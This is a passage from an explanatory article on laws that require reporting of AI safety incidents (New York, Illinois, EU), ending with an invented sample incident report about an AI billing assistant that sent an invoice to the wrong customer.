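New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The version that legislators passed in 2025 required reports to include the date, the reasons the event qualified and a plain description. It likewise did not require them to identify the cause or who or what was at fault. The Paypers describes Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, as a similar law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026)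 adds that Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Auditors might examine how a company handles incidents, but an annual audit does not investigate each one.

The California law would not have required a report on the PocketOS deletion, which injured nobody and fell far short of a catastrophe. It probably would not have required one for the actions described in Anthropic's October report either, if their impact was as small as the company says.

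European regulators have shown more interest in causes. Ezell and colleagues quote a 2025 draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which committed companies to reporting the "chain of events" behind a serious incident and a "root cause analysis". At that time the EU had not explained how to do this analysis. A company that looked for only one root cause could still blame "user error".

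### A sample report

A small firm can write a useful report on one page. The sample below covers the Harlow invoice and, like the case, is invented. It lists the AI's action and the human decisions on separate lines. It identifies people by role rather than by name because its purpose is to repair the process, and because fear of punishment can discourage future reports.

"Evidence" means a record or first-hand account that someone else can check. "Judgement" means an inference, a prediction or an opinion about what someone should have done. Each correction has one owner, who must make sure it happens but did not necessarily contribute to the error.

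**Incident report, 3 April: invoice sent to the wrong customer**

On 2 April the clerk typed "send Harlow the March invoice". The billing assistant found two customers called Harlow, chose the first, and emailed Harlow & Sons' invoice to Harlow Ltd, a competitor. The office manager had switched off the confirmation step in January, and nobody read the address before the email went out.

| Part of the incident | Finding | Basis |
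|---|---|---|
| The AI's action | The assistant selected Harlow Ltd and sent the email | **Evidence:** activity log and sent email |
| The AI's error | It should have asked which Harlow the clerk meant | **Judgement:** the log shows two matches and no question |
| The user's decision | The clerk gave only a surname, which had worked before | **Evidence:** her account and earlier requests in the log |
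| The firm's decision | The office manager switched off the confirmation step because she thought it was redundant | **Evidence:** settings history and her account |
| The supplier's decision | The supplier designed the search to take the first match | **Evidence:** the supplier's written reply |
| Effect on the customer | Harlow Ltd received its rival's prices | **Evidence:** sent email. We do not know whether anyone opened it |
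| What might have prevented it | The confirmation step would probably have stopped the email | **Judgement:** this depends on the clerk reading the address |
| Risk of a repeat | Another 49 invoices this month are for customers with similar names | **Evidence** for the number, from the customer list. **Judgement** that the same error could affect them |

| Correction | Owner | Deadline | How we will check it |
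|---|---|---|---|
| Tell Harlow & Sons what happened and ask Harlow Ltd to delete the email | Owner of the firm | 3 April | Both companies reply |
| Check the addresses on the other 49 invoices, with an hour free of other work | Clerk | Before they go out | She lists every address she corrects |
| Switch the confirmation step back on and require the owner's approval to change it | Office manager | 3 April | She tries to send a test invoice without confirming it |
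| Add a customer number to every record with a similar name | Office manager | 10 April | The clerk searches for ten of the names |
| Get the supplier to make the assistant ask when two customers match | Owner of the firm | 30 April | The office manager runs ten test requests with duplicate names |

We do not know whether the clerk will keep reading each address after she has confirmed a few hundred correct ones. The owner will test this in May with ten planted errors and add the number the clerk catches to this report.
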